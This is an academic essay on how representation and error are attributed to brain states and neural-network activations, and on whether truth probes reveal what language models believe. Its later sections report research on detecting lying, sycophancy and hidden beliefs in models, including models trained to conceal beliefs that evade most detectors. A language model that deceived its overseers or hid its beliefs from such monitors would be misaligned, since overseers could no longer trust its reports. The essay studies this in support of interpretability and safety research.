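Baker and colleagues use an illusion to show where the standard of error comes from. The two slots and round hole of an American electrical outlet can look like a face. Suppose an outlet produces exactly the same activity as a real face in the fusiform face area (FFA), a region that responds strongly to faces. (The study that supplied their pictures did report differences.) If a state represents whatever it carries information about, this activity represents "face or outlet" and is correct in both cases, which is the disjunction problem again.

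The response to the outlet is an error if we assume that the area has a task such as identifying people, but the same response is a success for a photographer looking for objects that resemble faces.

Calling the response an error can also rest on an assumption about how the brain reads the activity, even if the outlet and the face produce different activity. Suppose a neuron fires 4 to 6 spikes for faces, 8 for outlets, and 1 for most other things. A later stage that treats any count above 3 as a face will mistake outlets for faces, but one that treats only counts between 3 and 7 as faces will not. The neuron's activity is the same in both cases, so the recording alone cannot show whether the brain has made a mistake.

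Neither assumption has to be arbitrary. Researchers can investigate what later stages respond to, and a theory like Shea's uses an animal's history to identify its tasks. Kevin Mitchell, another contributor to the special issue that Sprevak and Fallon introduced, suggests starting with what is good or bad for the organism's continued existence and looking for evidence in its behaviour, learning and evolution. On that view, the photographer's project doesn't change what the FFA is for, although it may change what she does with its output. But a decoding study includes none of this evidence. If its classifier labels an outlet "face", the classifier has made a mistake, but that doesn't establish whether the brain has made one too.

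### Correcting a state to see whether the output improves

Harding gives researchers a way to test for misrepresentation by intervening on a network. If the network uses a piece of information, its performance should drop when they remove it. If that information was wrong, correcting it should improve performance.

Let *p* be the true probabilities of the labels of a property *Z*, let *h* be the activation vector, and let *a*(*h*) be the vector after the intervention. The intervention must satisfy

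KL(*p* ‖ *g*(*a*(*h*))) < KL(*p* ‖ *g*(*h*))

for every successful probe *g* that could plausibly stand in for the later layers. In other words, it must move every plausible reading of the state closer to the truth. As in her test of use, it must also leave the information about other properties almost unchanged. Harding then says that *h* misrepresents *Z* if and only if such a correction improves the output.

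Her example is an imagined mistake by BERT. Suppose the model has been trained further to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". One possible explanation is that it represented "waltzes" as a verb, as in "she waltzes", when it is a noun here. The true distribution gives "noun" a probability of 1. If a probe on some layer gives "noun" a probability of only 0.1, the divergence is −log₂ 0.1, about 3.3 bits. An intervention that raises the probability to 0.6 reduces the divergence to about 0.7 bits. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, that layer misrepresented the word. If BERT's judgement does not improve, the explanation fails for that layer, and researchers can try it on others.

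Harding distinguishes this error from having no representation. A layer can be wrong about the part of speech of "waltzes" only if its states generally track parts of speech.

Transplanting activations from another sentence is not enough. Researchers could transplant the state for "waltzes" from "John danced two waltzes", where the model perhaps treats it as a noun. Harding points out that this shows what would happen if the layer were in its state for a different sentence, which is not necessarily what would happen if it had represented the original correctly. The researchers would also have to assume that the model got the other sentence right.

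Her criterion makes some progress on the disjunction problem. If the invented plural state means "the subject is plural", it is wrong when it occurs after "The key to the cabinets". That error explains why the model chose the wrong verb, and moving the state towards "singular" should make the model choose "is". If the state means "the subject is plural, or this is one of those misleading singular sentences", it is already correct, so there is nothing to correct and no explanation of the wrong verb.

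This depends on how researchers score the output, since the corrected state would do worse on a text whose writer had mistakenly written "are". Like Baker and colleagues' outlet, Harding's criterion identifies an error only relative to a task, but it uses the same task for every input, so researchers can't choose one afterwards to suit a particular case.

The true answer may also be uncertain. In another of Harding's invented examples, GPT-3 is given the sentence "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and answers that the patient was unwell. When "he" replaces "she", it answers that the doctor was. The hypothesis is that the model represents the doctor as male. Since the sentence doesn't give the doctor's sex, the true distribution might be an even split, and correcting the model's state would mean changing it so that the probes' predictions were less certain. Any improvement would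 be that the model's choice between the two people no longer depended on the pronoun.

An improvement can also mislead, because the intervention on "waltzes" may have pushed BERT towards accepting sentences in general. Researchers could check by making the same change in "Him danced waltzes across the room", which is also ungrammatical because of "Him". If BERT now accepts this sentence too, the change did more than correct the part of speech. They could also deliberately introduce the opposite error by moving "walked" towards "noun" in "John danced walked across the room", which should make BERT accept a sentence it had rightly rejected.

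Harding's criterion misses some errors because they cancel out. Suppose both of the toy robot's registers read one unit too high. The difference between them is still right, so the robot stops at the charger. If an engineer corrects only the register for the robot's own position, the robot will stop one unit past the charger, and if she corrects both, it will do no better than before. By the criterion, neither register misrepresents anything, though most people would say both are wrong. This is a problem if Harding means the criterion as a definition, but she presents her criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

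Experiments that change a state do not always test for error in this sense. In Othello-GPT, the researchers replaced a correct board with a false one, which created a misrepresentation instead of repairing one. To study the model's own mistakes, they would start with positions where it predicts an illegal move, find a square that the probes read wrongly, correct only that square, and see whether the illegal move disappears. Chen and colleagues' experiment on city names came closer to a repair, but pushing the activations towards the correct locations helped only slightly, so there is little reason to think that misplaced cities had caused the models' mistakes.

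In a brain, stimulating MT might serve as a very crude correction. If the dots are moving in the direction the stimulated neurons prefer, the current should make the monkey more likely to answer correctly. But the current biases the answer in the same direction whether or not the monkey was about to make a mistake, so the improvement would not show that the earlier activity misrepresented the motion.

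### Properties that always go together

Harding's test requires an intervention that corrects one property and leaves the others alone, which is not always possible. Suppose researchers train a network to sort apples of a variety that is always red when ripe and green when unripe. One layer contains a single number, 1 for ripe red apples and −1 for unripe green ones. A ripeness probe and a colour probe will both learn to read this number. Any change to it will affect both probes' outputs in the same way, so no intervention can meet Harding's control condition. The measures of Pohl and colleagues don't help either, because ripeness never varies among apples of one colour, so the response's sensitivity to ripeness, given colour, is undefined (zero divided by zero).

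Harding suggests testing how closely two properties are tied together inside a network by making random changes to the activations and checking whether the outputs of the two properties' probes always change together. They would in the apple network, but not in a network that stored colour and ripeness in separate numbers. If researchers can't change either property without changing the other, she is willing to say that it is indeterminate which one the activations represent.

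That conclusion can be premature. Testing the network on an unfamiliar variety of apple that is green when ripe would separate colour from ripeness. If the number stays at −1, the network is responding to colour, and researchers who tested only the original variety would have mistaken a gap in their evidence for a fact about the network. Better-chosen stimuli can also remove many of the confounds in decoding studies, such as a stimulus set in which all the living things happen to be small.

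But the green apple shows only what the state responds to. The state is right about this apple if it represents colour and wrong if it represents ripeness. The network's training may help decide between the two. Suppose people tasted the apples, and training rewarded the network for picking out the ones they liked. Responding to colour then helped the network succeed only because colour went with ripeness, so Shea's theory would favour ripeness, and the network has made a mistake. If the labels came from someone who sorted the apples by colour, the theory would favour colour. On this theory, the state would represent different properties in the two networks even if their weights were identical, so no intervention on the activations could reveal which property it represents.

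Sometimes the training history doesn't distinguish the two properties either. If whoever supplied the labels used both taste and colour, and it didn't matter which, no further fact about the network or its training would make the content "ripe" rather than "red". The indeterminacy would be in the system itself, as Shea thinks it may be for the state behind the frog's strike.

Ramsey treats a lack of determinate content as a reason not to call a sensory state a representation. That seems too strict. The apple network's state could mean either "red" or "ripe", but it clearly isn't about the apple's weight. It can still be wrong, since a value of 1 for an unripe green apple would be an error on either interpretation.

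Egan, who treats content as a gloss, would deny that the state has an exact content to discover. Mace and Roskies explain in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that she does not think any substantive relation between a state and the world determines exactly what the state is about. Researchers may therefore choose "red" or "ripe" according to what they want to explain. She can accept everything the experiments reveal about what drives the state and what it affects. The disagreement is only about whether the network was wrong about the green apple. If the training rewarded ripe apples, there is good reason to say the network was wrong, based on what made it succeed and not on what researchers find convenient.

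## Beliefs in language models as a test case

Language models sometimes output falsehoods that a probe on their activations would identify as false. A model may be repeating a common misconception, or a user may have told it to lie. If a probe could read what the model believes, researchers could compare that belief with the output, even on questions they can't answer themselves. Several groups have built probes for this purpose. These probes face the same problem as the apple network, whose state could mean "ripe" or "red" because the two always occurred together. Many other properties correlate with truth, and a probe may be detecting one of those instead.

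Three claims about truth in a language model should be kept apart. Truth is *decodable* if a probe can use the model's activations to tell true sentences from false ones. Truth is *represented* if the model has states that have the content that a given sentence is true, can be wrong, and are used by later layers. The model *believes* the sentence if it also relies on that content as a believer would when it answers questions, draws conclusions and chooses what to do.

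### Learning from labelled sentences

Azaria and Mitchell built a well-known truth probe in 2023. They collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" (false). They ran each statement through a language model and trained a small network to predict from one layer's activations whether the statement was true. They trained this probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth to find out whether it had learned something more general than facts about animals or cities.

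In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers. Their probes' accuracy ranged from 69 to 97 per cent, depending on the topic and the layer. They then tested probes on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

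| Subject and layer | Original sentences (%) | Negated sentences (%) | Negated sentences, after extra training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts, layer 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Scientific facts, layer 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Scientific facts, layer 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |
| Companies, layer 60 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |
| Companies, layer 56 | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| Companies, layer 52 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |

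A probe that ignored the word "not" would get about 18 per cent of the negated scientific facts right, because it would be wrong about the negation of every sentence it had classified correctly. The actual scores lie between that and chance. The extra training helped only a little, even though it included the original version of every test sentence and negated sentences on the other subject. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had found some property that correlated with truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere.

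More varied training sentences would remove some of these properties, but not all. Researchers can only train on sentences they can label with confidence, which excludes "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices". Among the remaining sentences, truth coincides almost perfectly with being commonly believed, easy to check online and accepted by scientists. Labels can also be wrong. One of the original datasets included the statement that humans have five senses, which is debatable. If that statement is labelled true, a probe that detects what textbooks contain will score better than one that detects truth.

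Even a probe that always gave the right answer might not report the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they contradict what he believes and acts on when he buys shares. Similarly, training rewards a probe for being right about the world, not for matching the model's beliefs.

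### Searching for consistency

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that *x* is true, then

*p*(*x*) + *p*(not *x*) = 1

This holds even if nobody knows whether *x* is true. The method takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (*x*⁺) and once with "No" (*x*⁻). The researchers record the activations for both versions. They subtract the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and likewise for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. They then train a linear probe to minimise the average of

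[*p*(*x*⁺) + *p*(*x*⁻) − 1]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The first term penalises inconsistency. On its own, it would allow the probe to answer 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises a lack of confidence. Answers of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, answers of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, and answers of 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of only 0.0001. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that because training pushes every answer towards 0 or 1, the probe's outputs cannot show how confident the language model is.

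Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also placed a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one. For one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the method's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The method looked like a way to find out what a model "knows" when its output is unreliable.

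However, many properties other than truth are consistent in this way. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. Take the feature "the question has an even number of words", and let *h* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that outputs *h* for the "Yes" version and 1 − *h* for the "No" version has a loss of exactly zero, although its output doesn't depend on which answer is correct. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can compute such a feature from real activations, or that training would find it.

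Their experiments showed that this does happen. They asked a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The accuracy of contrast-consistent search fell to chance, and many of the probes it produced identified the added word perfectly. In another version, they added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" to the prompt, and the probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. They also wrote in the prompt that everyone copies Alice's answers, so the probes may have tracked the model's knowledge of what the speaker in the text would say next, rather than its own view of the film.

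The consistency condition may contribute little to the method's performance. Farquhar and colleagues cite an estimate that one can get 97 to 98 per cent of that performance by taking the direction along which the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations vary most. This suggests that the method finds the most prominent feature in the activations, which is only sometimes truth.

When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b with plain sentences and their negations, its accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent. The lowest possible score is 50, because the method does not identify which group of answers is true, and researchers choose the labelling that scores higher. At layer 56, the average output was 0.990 for sentences without "not" and 0.012 for sentences with it. These averages are close to 1 and 0 and sum to almost exactly 1, so the probe was confident and consistent,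 but it had learned to detect negation.

### Later tests of generalisation

These failures involved models that are now old, and later research partly explains them. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions the conclusion about negation and proposes that transfer depends more on the language model than on the probe. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes on every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, their main model, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 (chance is 0.5), which means they almost always ranked false sentences above true ones.

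A probe would behave like this if it detected whether the city and the country belong together, since a matching pair makes an ordinary sentence true and a negated one false. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both ordinary and negated sentences. The choice of layer can't fully explain the earlier failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann had used the last layers of LLaMA 30b. Their result may have depended on that model, as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* would suggest.

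Some probes transfer well between topics. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96. This rose to 1.0 when the prompt asked the model to judge each statement. True sums and true statements about cities share no obvious feature apart from correctness, so this is better evidence for a general code than success on new cities would be.

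Transfer was much worse for statements that take several steps to check. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers. If a model cannot count the cities reliably, it may have no settled belief for a probe to detect.

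*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but did little better than chance on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

To test for *sycophantic lying*, the researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again after a user had claimed expertise and named a preferred answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. But people who change their answers after hearing from an expert have not necessarily lied. If the model's internal assessment changed along with its answer, a good truth probe should not detect a lie. Labeling these answers as lies therefore requires already knowing what the model believed when it gave them.

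In *expectation-inverted lying*, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user would then expect falsehoods, so the researchers counted true statements as lies. A probe for literal truth should score close to 0 on these labels, and a probe for whether a statement meets the user's expectations should score close to 1. A score near 0.55 suggests that the probes tracked neither.

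A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has truth directions at every level of generality, from those that work in a single domain to those that work in all. But a general probe can exist without a general state. Suppose true and false sentences about geography produce the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and honest and sycophantic answers produce (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe along (1, 0) separates the geography sentences perfectly but can't distinguish honest answers from sycophantic ones. A probe along (1, 1) does both, even though neither coordinate tracks truth in both domains and the network may never add the two.

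Ying and colleagues raise this possibility because the general direction did poorly when they tried to steer a model with it. They added directions to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B while it answered factual questions, and measured the ratio of the right answer's probability to a wrong answer's. Directions specific to one domain increased this ratio by about 5 per cent on average, while the general direction reduced it by about 7 per cent. The effects are small, and the questions were all factual, which favours the specific directions. Still, the evidence that the model uses the general direction is weaker than the evidence that it uses the specific ones, even though the general direction best supports the claim that truth is decodable everywhere.

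Probes have had more success with models that researchers trained to answer wrongly. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models that make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Linear probes, especially on the middle layers, usually gave the right answer even when the model did not. In this respect, the middle layers resemble retinotopic cortex in the study of incorrect trials. The right answer may be knowledge that the model conceals, or it may be left over from earlier processing that the model learned to ignore during the new training.

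Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared four lie detectors on a harder version of this problem. Two used activation probes, one used the probabilities of the model's answers, and one was a judge that read the model's written reasoning. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four worked better on more capable models when prompts told the models to lie. Cooney then tested 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, using their written reasoning to confirm that they held them. The probes and the probability-based detector did much worse on these models. The judge still reached an accuracy of 0.82, where guessing would give 0.5, partly because the confirmation process had favoured models whose reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

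### Four standards for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for treating a model's internal state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call the state a belief.

*Accuracy* requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on subjects where the model should know the answers. Otherwise, they could not help explain why the model succeeds. Philosophers who study how to interpret an unknown language similarly assume that its speakers are mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Asking whether the beliefs are reasonable given what the model has read might be fairer, but this is much harder to test. The accuracy requirement rules out states that have nothing to do with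 truth, but a state that tracks what is commonly believed could still meet it.

*Coherence* requires the beliefs to fit together. A probe should give opposite answers to a sentence and its negation, the same answer to two sentences with the same meaning, and consistent answers to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". This rules out the property "true and contains no negation". Neither "Paris is in Australia" nor "Paris is not in Australia" has that property, so a probe that tracked it would give them probabilities that add up to 0 instead of 1. A test that includes combinations also counts against "most people believe it". If a third of people believe only *A*, a third only *B*, and a third both, then most believe *A* and most believe *B*, but most do not believe both.

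Accuracy and coherence are complementary standards. Coherence cannot rule out that a representation tracks "true in a certain imaginary world", because the truths of an imaginary world can be as consistent as those of the real one. Accuracy can rule this out if the imaginary world differs from ours on the test questions. But coherence can also be tested on sentences nobody can label, such as "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way", where accuracy cannot be tested.

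That sentence is also a problem for probes that can only classify sentences as true or false, since the model presumably believes neither that the number is even nor that it is odd. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) replaces the two-way probe with one with more classes.

*Uniformity* requires the same method of decoding to work in every domain. If a direction meant "true" for cities and "false" for numbers, decoding it would take two methods. Uniformity would allow researchers to apply a probe to questions they cannot answer themselves. It is not enough on its own, since a detector of the word "not" also works equally well in every domain. The results of Poulis and colleagues and of Ying and colleagues suggest that current models only partly meet this standard.

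Uniformity is also the standard that has least to do with belief itself. A person's brain might store beliefs about faces and geography in different ways, and they would still be beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this, but defend uniformity as a practical requirement, because researchers could not do much with a belief if they had no idea where to look for it. Herrmann and Levinstein would allow different layers for different kinds of sentence, as long as a theory predicted which layer to use.

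*Use* requires the model to rely on the state in a way that suits a belief. In one of their examples, a model reads that someone who wants to stay dry can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If the researcher moves the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. This is a better test than asking the model whether the sentence is true, because a state that only controlled whether the model says "true" or "false" would pass the simpler test.

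Deception can also help distinguish a belief from a state that only controls the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker. Suppose a researcher sets the state for "Paris is in France" to "false". If the state is a belief, an honest model should now deny the sentence, and a model told to lie should assert it. If the state only controls the answer, both should deny it. Showing that a model uses a state is still not enough to show that the state is a belief, since many states affect the output but have nothing to do with truth.

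Harding's conditions for representing a simple property, such as grammatical number, only partly overlap with these standards. Her requirement that activations carry information corresponds to accuracy, and both accounts require use. Her account has no counterpart to coherence or uniformity, because a representation of "plural" does not have to obey the laws of logic across sentences or apply in the same way to geography and arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein also drop her separate condition about misrepresentation, because a state that marks sentences as true can mark a false one as true. Use is harder to test for beliefs. Changing "people" from plural to singular should make the model continue with "is", but the effect of changing a belief depends on what else the model represents and on its goals.

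An internal state could meet all four standards and still represent someone else's belief rather than the model's own. A language model learns to predict what people write, so it would benefit from a state that tracked what a well-informed author would assert. Such a state would be accurate, fairly coherent and the same for every topic, and the model would use it.

### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

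In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) describes this gap more generally. He distinguishes between finding a *concept* in a network and finding a *proposition* together with an *attitude* towards it. If researchers discover that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", so they need to know how the concepts combine. They also need to know whether the model wants the proposition to be true, believes it, or only supposes it for the sake of argument. Chalmers calls the ultimate aim *thought logging*, a running list of a system's attitudes, such as "Goal: I win this game of chess" followed by "Judge (credence 0.8): If I move Qf8, I will win".

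Most probes find only concepts, but some come closer to propositions. Belinda Li and colleagues gave a model short stories about an imaginary world and trained probes to read details such as whether a certain chest contained a key. Chalmers includes the Othello probes in this group because "there is a black tile on e4" is a complete proposition. He thinks the interventions make a strong case that Othello-GPT has something like an attitude to the state of its board.

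Using a separate probe for each proposition soon becomes impractical, since 100 names and 50 countries give 5,000 propositions about who lives where. Feng and colleagues instead used the way a network *binds* concepts together. Suppose a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Maria lives in Peru. One probe finds the names in the activations and another finds the countries, but this does not show who lives in which country. The researchers found that the vectors for two bound concepts share values in a particular subspace, a small set of directions. If the vectors for Greg and Italy both have the values (1, 0) there, and those for Maria and Peru both have (0, 1), a third probe can match the pairs and output "Greg lives in Italy".

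Chalmers calls this work suggestive but "far from open-ended", because researchers must decide in advance which kinds of proposition to look for. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into millions of features without needing labeled data, are less restricted, but they mostly find concepts rather than propositions. He suggests combining the two methods. Probes also need training examples whose truth the researchers know, and these are hard to get for most topics in a model's output, though easy for a board game.

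Neither kind of probe identifies the attitude taken toward a proposition. "Greg wishes he lived in Italy" might bind the same two vectors as "Greg lives in Italy". For truth probes, Poulis and colleagues cite work by Schouten and others in which adding a premise to the prompt changed a probe's assessment of the sentence that followed. If a story in the prompt says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and the probe then outputs "true" for "The Eiffel Tower is in Italy", the model may now believe this or may only be inferring it from a supposition. Researchers could test this by ending the story and asking for travel advice, which only a belief should still affect.

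Many philosophers would say that only something with a mind can believe, and it is controversial whether language models have minds. Chalmers avoids the dispute by proposing *generalised* propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. A thermostat has such attitudes when it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. A language model can easily have something like beliefs in this sense, so the question becomes which ones it has. This sense is enough for many purposes in safety research, but anyone who reports that a model "believes" something should say that they are using the word this way.

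### From representing the world to believing something

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) make the most thorough case that language models meet the conditions the main theories set for representation. They identify five conditions and cite evidence for each. First, internal states must carry information about the world. Probes can read the board from Othello-GPT's internal states with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Second, these states must cause behaviour, and editing the encoded board changes the model's moves. Third, they must support sensible reasoning. Othello-GPT plays equally well in games that begin with an opening move missing from its training data. Fourth, their structure must mirror the world's. GPT-3 could name shades of blue after seeing only examples of red shades. Fifth, a selection process must have produced them, and training keeps the weights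 that reduce error.

Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on text cannot connect its words to things. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that cats cause text about cats, which in turn causes activations about cats. They add that a capable system could form hypotheses about what produced the text, as scientists do about things they cannot see. They also answer the objection that models are only trained to predict words, arguing that representing the world may be a good way to do so. They answer the objection that models only memorise by citing a network trained on modular addition (which wraps around, like hours on a clock). The network first memorised its examples and then learned a general method that also worked on new ones.

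These replies refute the claim that language models *cannot* represent the world. The evidence that they do represent it is less unified than it looks, because it comes from different networks and concerns different properties. The best causal evidence concerns an Othello board in a small model that was never trained on sentences. The evidence about colours comes from GPT-3's answers, not its activations. Together, the evidence shows that each condition is met by some language model for some property, but showing that a model represents *truth* requires finding a single state that meets all the conditions.

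The selection condition is especially hard to meet for a state that is supposed to represent truth. As in the example of Poland's capital, training on text rewards a state for helping to predict what people write, even when they are mistaken. Later training on human ratings rewards answers that raters approve of, and raters can be mistaken too. On a theory like Shea's, the state's content might therefore be "people accept this" rather than "this is true". Researchers could apply Shea's test for choosing between candidate contents, using sentences where truth and common opinion differ.

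Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have beliefs. In their view, nearly every theory of belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and a model's outputs would have to be steady enough that goals and beliefs best explain them. They find the way models play games suggestive but not decisive.

A truth probe can't supply this evidence, however accurate it is. Suppose a probe outputs "true" when a model reads that humans have exactly five senses, but the same model tells someone who asks why they feel dizzy with their eyes shut that the inner ear provides a sense of balance. The model may believe that humans have five senses and have missed the conflict, as many people do. Or the probe may have found a state that tracks what textbooks say, while the model's answers about dizziness depend on something else. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have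 to change the state the probe reads and see whether the model's answers also change, across many questions that depend on the number of human senses without asking about it.

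## How artificial networks differ from brains as objects of study

A researcher can change one state in a language model and record how hundreds of its answers change, which nobody can do with a person's brain. But brains have other advantages for research, since they belong to animals that see and handle the things their brain states are supposed to represent, and biologists have a fair idea of what an animal's visual system is for. Most criticisms of decoding come from neuroscience, and how far they apply to probes depends on differences like these.

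### Access

fMRI measures neural activity indirectly, through slow, coarse changes in blood oxygen, whereas the activations of an artificial network are numbers in a computer's memory. Researchers can copy all of them, and the same input produces the same numbers again, apart from small rounding differences. Unlike people who decode V1, they don't have to worry about what the measured signal consists of. But a probe can still rely on an accidental feature of the inputs, as some V1 classifiers relied on the edges of the gratings.

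As measurement improves, a probe's failure becomes stronger evidence that a layer doesn't use a property, but its success becomes weaker evidence that the layer does. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a layer uses a property. If measurement is so good that a probe succeeds on 99 per cent of the layers that use the property and 90 per cent of those that don't, a success raises that probability only to 52 per cent, while a failure lowers it to 9 per cent. These figures are invented, but linear probes do succeed even on networks with random weights.

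Researchers with complete access to a network must also decide which parts to study. Williams and colleagues point out that the obvious parts, such as individual units and attention heads, often have no single recognisable function. One explanation is that networks store features *in superposition*, as nearly perpendicular directions that each involve many units. Researchers try to recover these features with sparse autoencoders, but the number they find depends on the settings they choose. One setting might produce a single feature that responds to all plural subjects, while another might produce separate features for plural people and plural objects.

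Many researchers take this to mean that they have not yet found the true set of features, but Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. Likewise, the best way to divide up a network may depend on whether one wants to control its output or detect deception. Researchers can use a probe without choosing a division because it reads the whole vector, but for the same reason its success does not show which parts of the vector it relies on.

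Even a perfect recording would need interpreting. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa give the example of the spots of light people see when they press on their closed eyes. Neurons in the retina respond to pressure as well as light, and a complete recording would show both responses. Scientists say that these neurons represent light because only the response to light is usually connected with the function of seeing. When a probe succeeds, access to every activation therefore strengthens the inference that the information is present, but weakens the further inference that the network uses it, unless researchers also use their access to intervene.

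### Readout

Researchers can split an artificial network at any layer and know exactly what each part computes, both the layers before the split, which Harding calls the upstream system, and the downstream system after it. In a brain, they would have to guess what the downstream system computes, and the many signals that run backwards would make it hard to decide where to split it.

But an exact formula does not come with a description of what it responds to. Suppose one unit in the next layer computes

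max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)

where *a* is 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular, and *b* is 1 until the main verb appears and 0 afterwards. The unit's output is 1 only when a plural subject is still waiting for its verb. A linear probe on *a* would be perfectly accurate and would suggest that the network reads "plural", although this unit responds to something more specific. The formula also doesn't mention subjects or verbs. Researchers can discover what *a* and *b* track only by running many sentences through the network, and a real unit may have thousands of inputs instead of two.

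Studying the network's behaviour can help. Williams and colleagues object to treating behavioural research as a rival to research on mechanisms, because unexpected mistakes and unusual cases often suggest what a mechanism does. Here, researchers could compare how the network handles sentences where a plural subject comes before the verb and sentences where it comes after.

An exact formula for a network can refute a conclusion drawn from a probe, but it does not make the probe's success better evidence that the network uses the information. Suppose a probe reads number along a direction to which every later component gives zero weight. Moving the activations along that direction cannot affect the output, however accurate the probe is (leaving aside the rescaling that many networks apply first). Makelov, Lange and Nanda relied on this kind of fact when they removed the disconnected part of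 a direction in GPT-2. A nonzero weight shows only that the network responds to something that varies along the direction.

### Function

Evolution left no written statement of what it selected V1 for. By contrast, the objective of a language model's first stage of training, *pre-training*, fits on one line. Training adjusts the weights to make the average value of

−log *p*(next token | preceding text)

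as small as possible. Harding notes that it is easier to specify task functions for networks than for organisms because networks have explicit objectives like this one.

A network trained on a simple objective can still have complex states. Different algorithms can perform the same task, so we can infer little from the task alone about which states a model uses to perform it. This is a problem for a popular view, described in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, that language models understand nothing because next-token prediction is simple.

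Most language models also go through more than one stage of training. Harding points out that pre-training and later tuning have different objectives, and that a model may then learn from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Developers also abandon unsuccessful models, which is another form of selection. Harding does not decide which of these processes determines a model's task functions. For her tests, she stipulates a task and a measure of output quality.

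Williams argues that a model's training history should determine whether an answer counts as a success or a failure. So in his example of Poland's capital, the same outdated answer is a success for a model with only pre-training and a failure for a tuned one. He means tuning by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its ratings guide further training of the language model. If the raters prefer true answers, being false counts against an answer.

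Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, separate a model's *proximate* function, predicting the next token, from its *ultimate* functions, which it fulfils by predicting tokens. Describing the world accurately could be an ultimate function. They think tuning for accuracy clearly establishes such functions and pre-training sometimes does too. Williams comes close to this view when he allows that a pre-trained model asked to imitate someone who is bad at geography might first represent a country's true capital and then move away from it. The model's overall task would be to produce probable text, but one of its internal states would have the function of matching the world.

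Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that goes through both pre-training and tuning, and another that goes through only pre-training but by extraordinary luck ends up with the same weights. A probe would have the same accuracy on both models, but they hold that any states which owe their content to tuning in the first would lack that content in the second.

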